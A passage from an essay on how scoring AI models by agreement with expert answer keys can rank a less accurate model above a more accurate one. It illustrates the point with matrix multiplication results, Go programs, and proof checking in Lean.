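Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. Multiplying two tables of $n$ by $n$ numbers takes about $n^3$ steps by the usual method, and many computer scientists thought the best possible method would need barely more than $n^2$, about as many as it takes to write down the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in this but had never seen a strong argument for it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the true power is 9/4. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000, that makes the work ten times what his colleagues had hoped, again ignoring constants.

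These overturned intuitions are exceptions. The October results described in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also include several that specialists had long expected, such as the theorem that randomness adds nothing to what computers with very little memory can do. So a specialist's opinion about an unproved statement was good evidence, but often weaker than the specialist's confidence suggested.

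### When the answer key is an expert

If experts write the answer key, a machine loses marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. An answer key based on popular opinion about shared birthdays has the same flaw. In 2015 a Go program would have lost marks for invading the corner early, and in September 2026 a model would have lost marks for saying that multiplication can be done faster than $n \log n$.

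Grading models against expert answers can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose experts answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses their answers as the key. One model imitates the experts, except for random slips on 5% of the questions. It matches the key 95% of the time, although only 86% of its answers are true. A second model answers 95% of the questions correctly, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors. It matches the key only 86% of the time, so the developer picks the imitator.

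The problem is much smaller for weak machines. With the same answer key, independent models that are right 60% and 70% of the time would score 58% and 66%, so they would still be ranked correctly. Agreement with experts is therefore a reasonable measure while machines are clearly worse than the experts, which may still be the case on some expert-scored tests of research taste. It becomes misleading as the machines catch up, when a developer most needs to know which one is better.

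In 2017, DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves in human games and another, for AlphaGo Zero, purely by self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day of training the self-taught program was beating it. If DeepMind had scored them by agreement with professionals, it would have chosen the weaker player.

Experts were wrong in these cases, but that doesn't mean developers should ignore them or reward machines for disagreeing with them. KataGo misjudged the rings, and amateurs judged them correctly. Someone who sees only that a machine and a person disagree can't tell whether the machine is right, as AlphaGo was with move 37, or wrong, as KataGo was about the rings.

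One remedy is to check who is right when a model and the experts disagree. In the example with 1,000 questions, the independent model disagrees with the experts on about 140 and is right on 95 of them. The imitator disagrees with the experts on about 50 and is right on only 5. Settling a few dozen of these disagreements would be enough to show which model is better, without checking the hundreds of questions on which everyone agrees.

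Overturning expert intuition requires a way to settle disputes without asking the same experts again. In Go, the rules decide who wins, and two programs can play thousands of games in the time it takes professionals to argue about one. Even so, it took an opponent looking for weaknesses to expose the problem with rings of stones. Mathematics has proofs, which a computer can check even when experts can't follow them. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

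In both fields, the results changed the experts' minds, and some of them learned from the machine. Disputes about research proposals and prose are harder to settle, because even a finished project may not show whether it was worth doing, and a story has no result to measure. If the editor and a model choose different drafts from the seven as the best, the editor can only ask more readers. If those readers agree with the editor, the model may be wrong, or its choice may reflect something that the editor and readers all missed.
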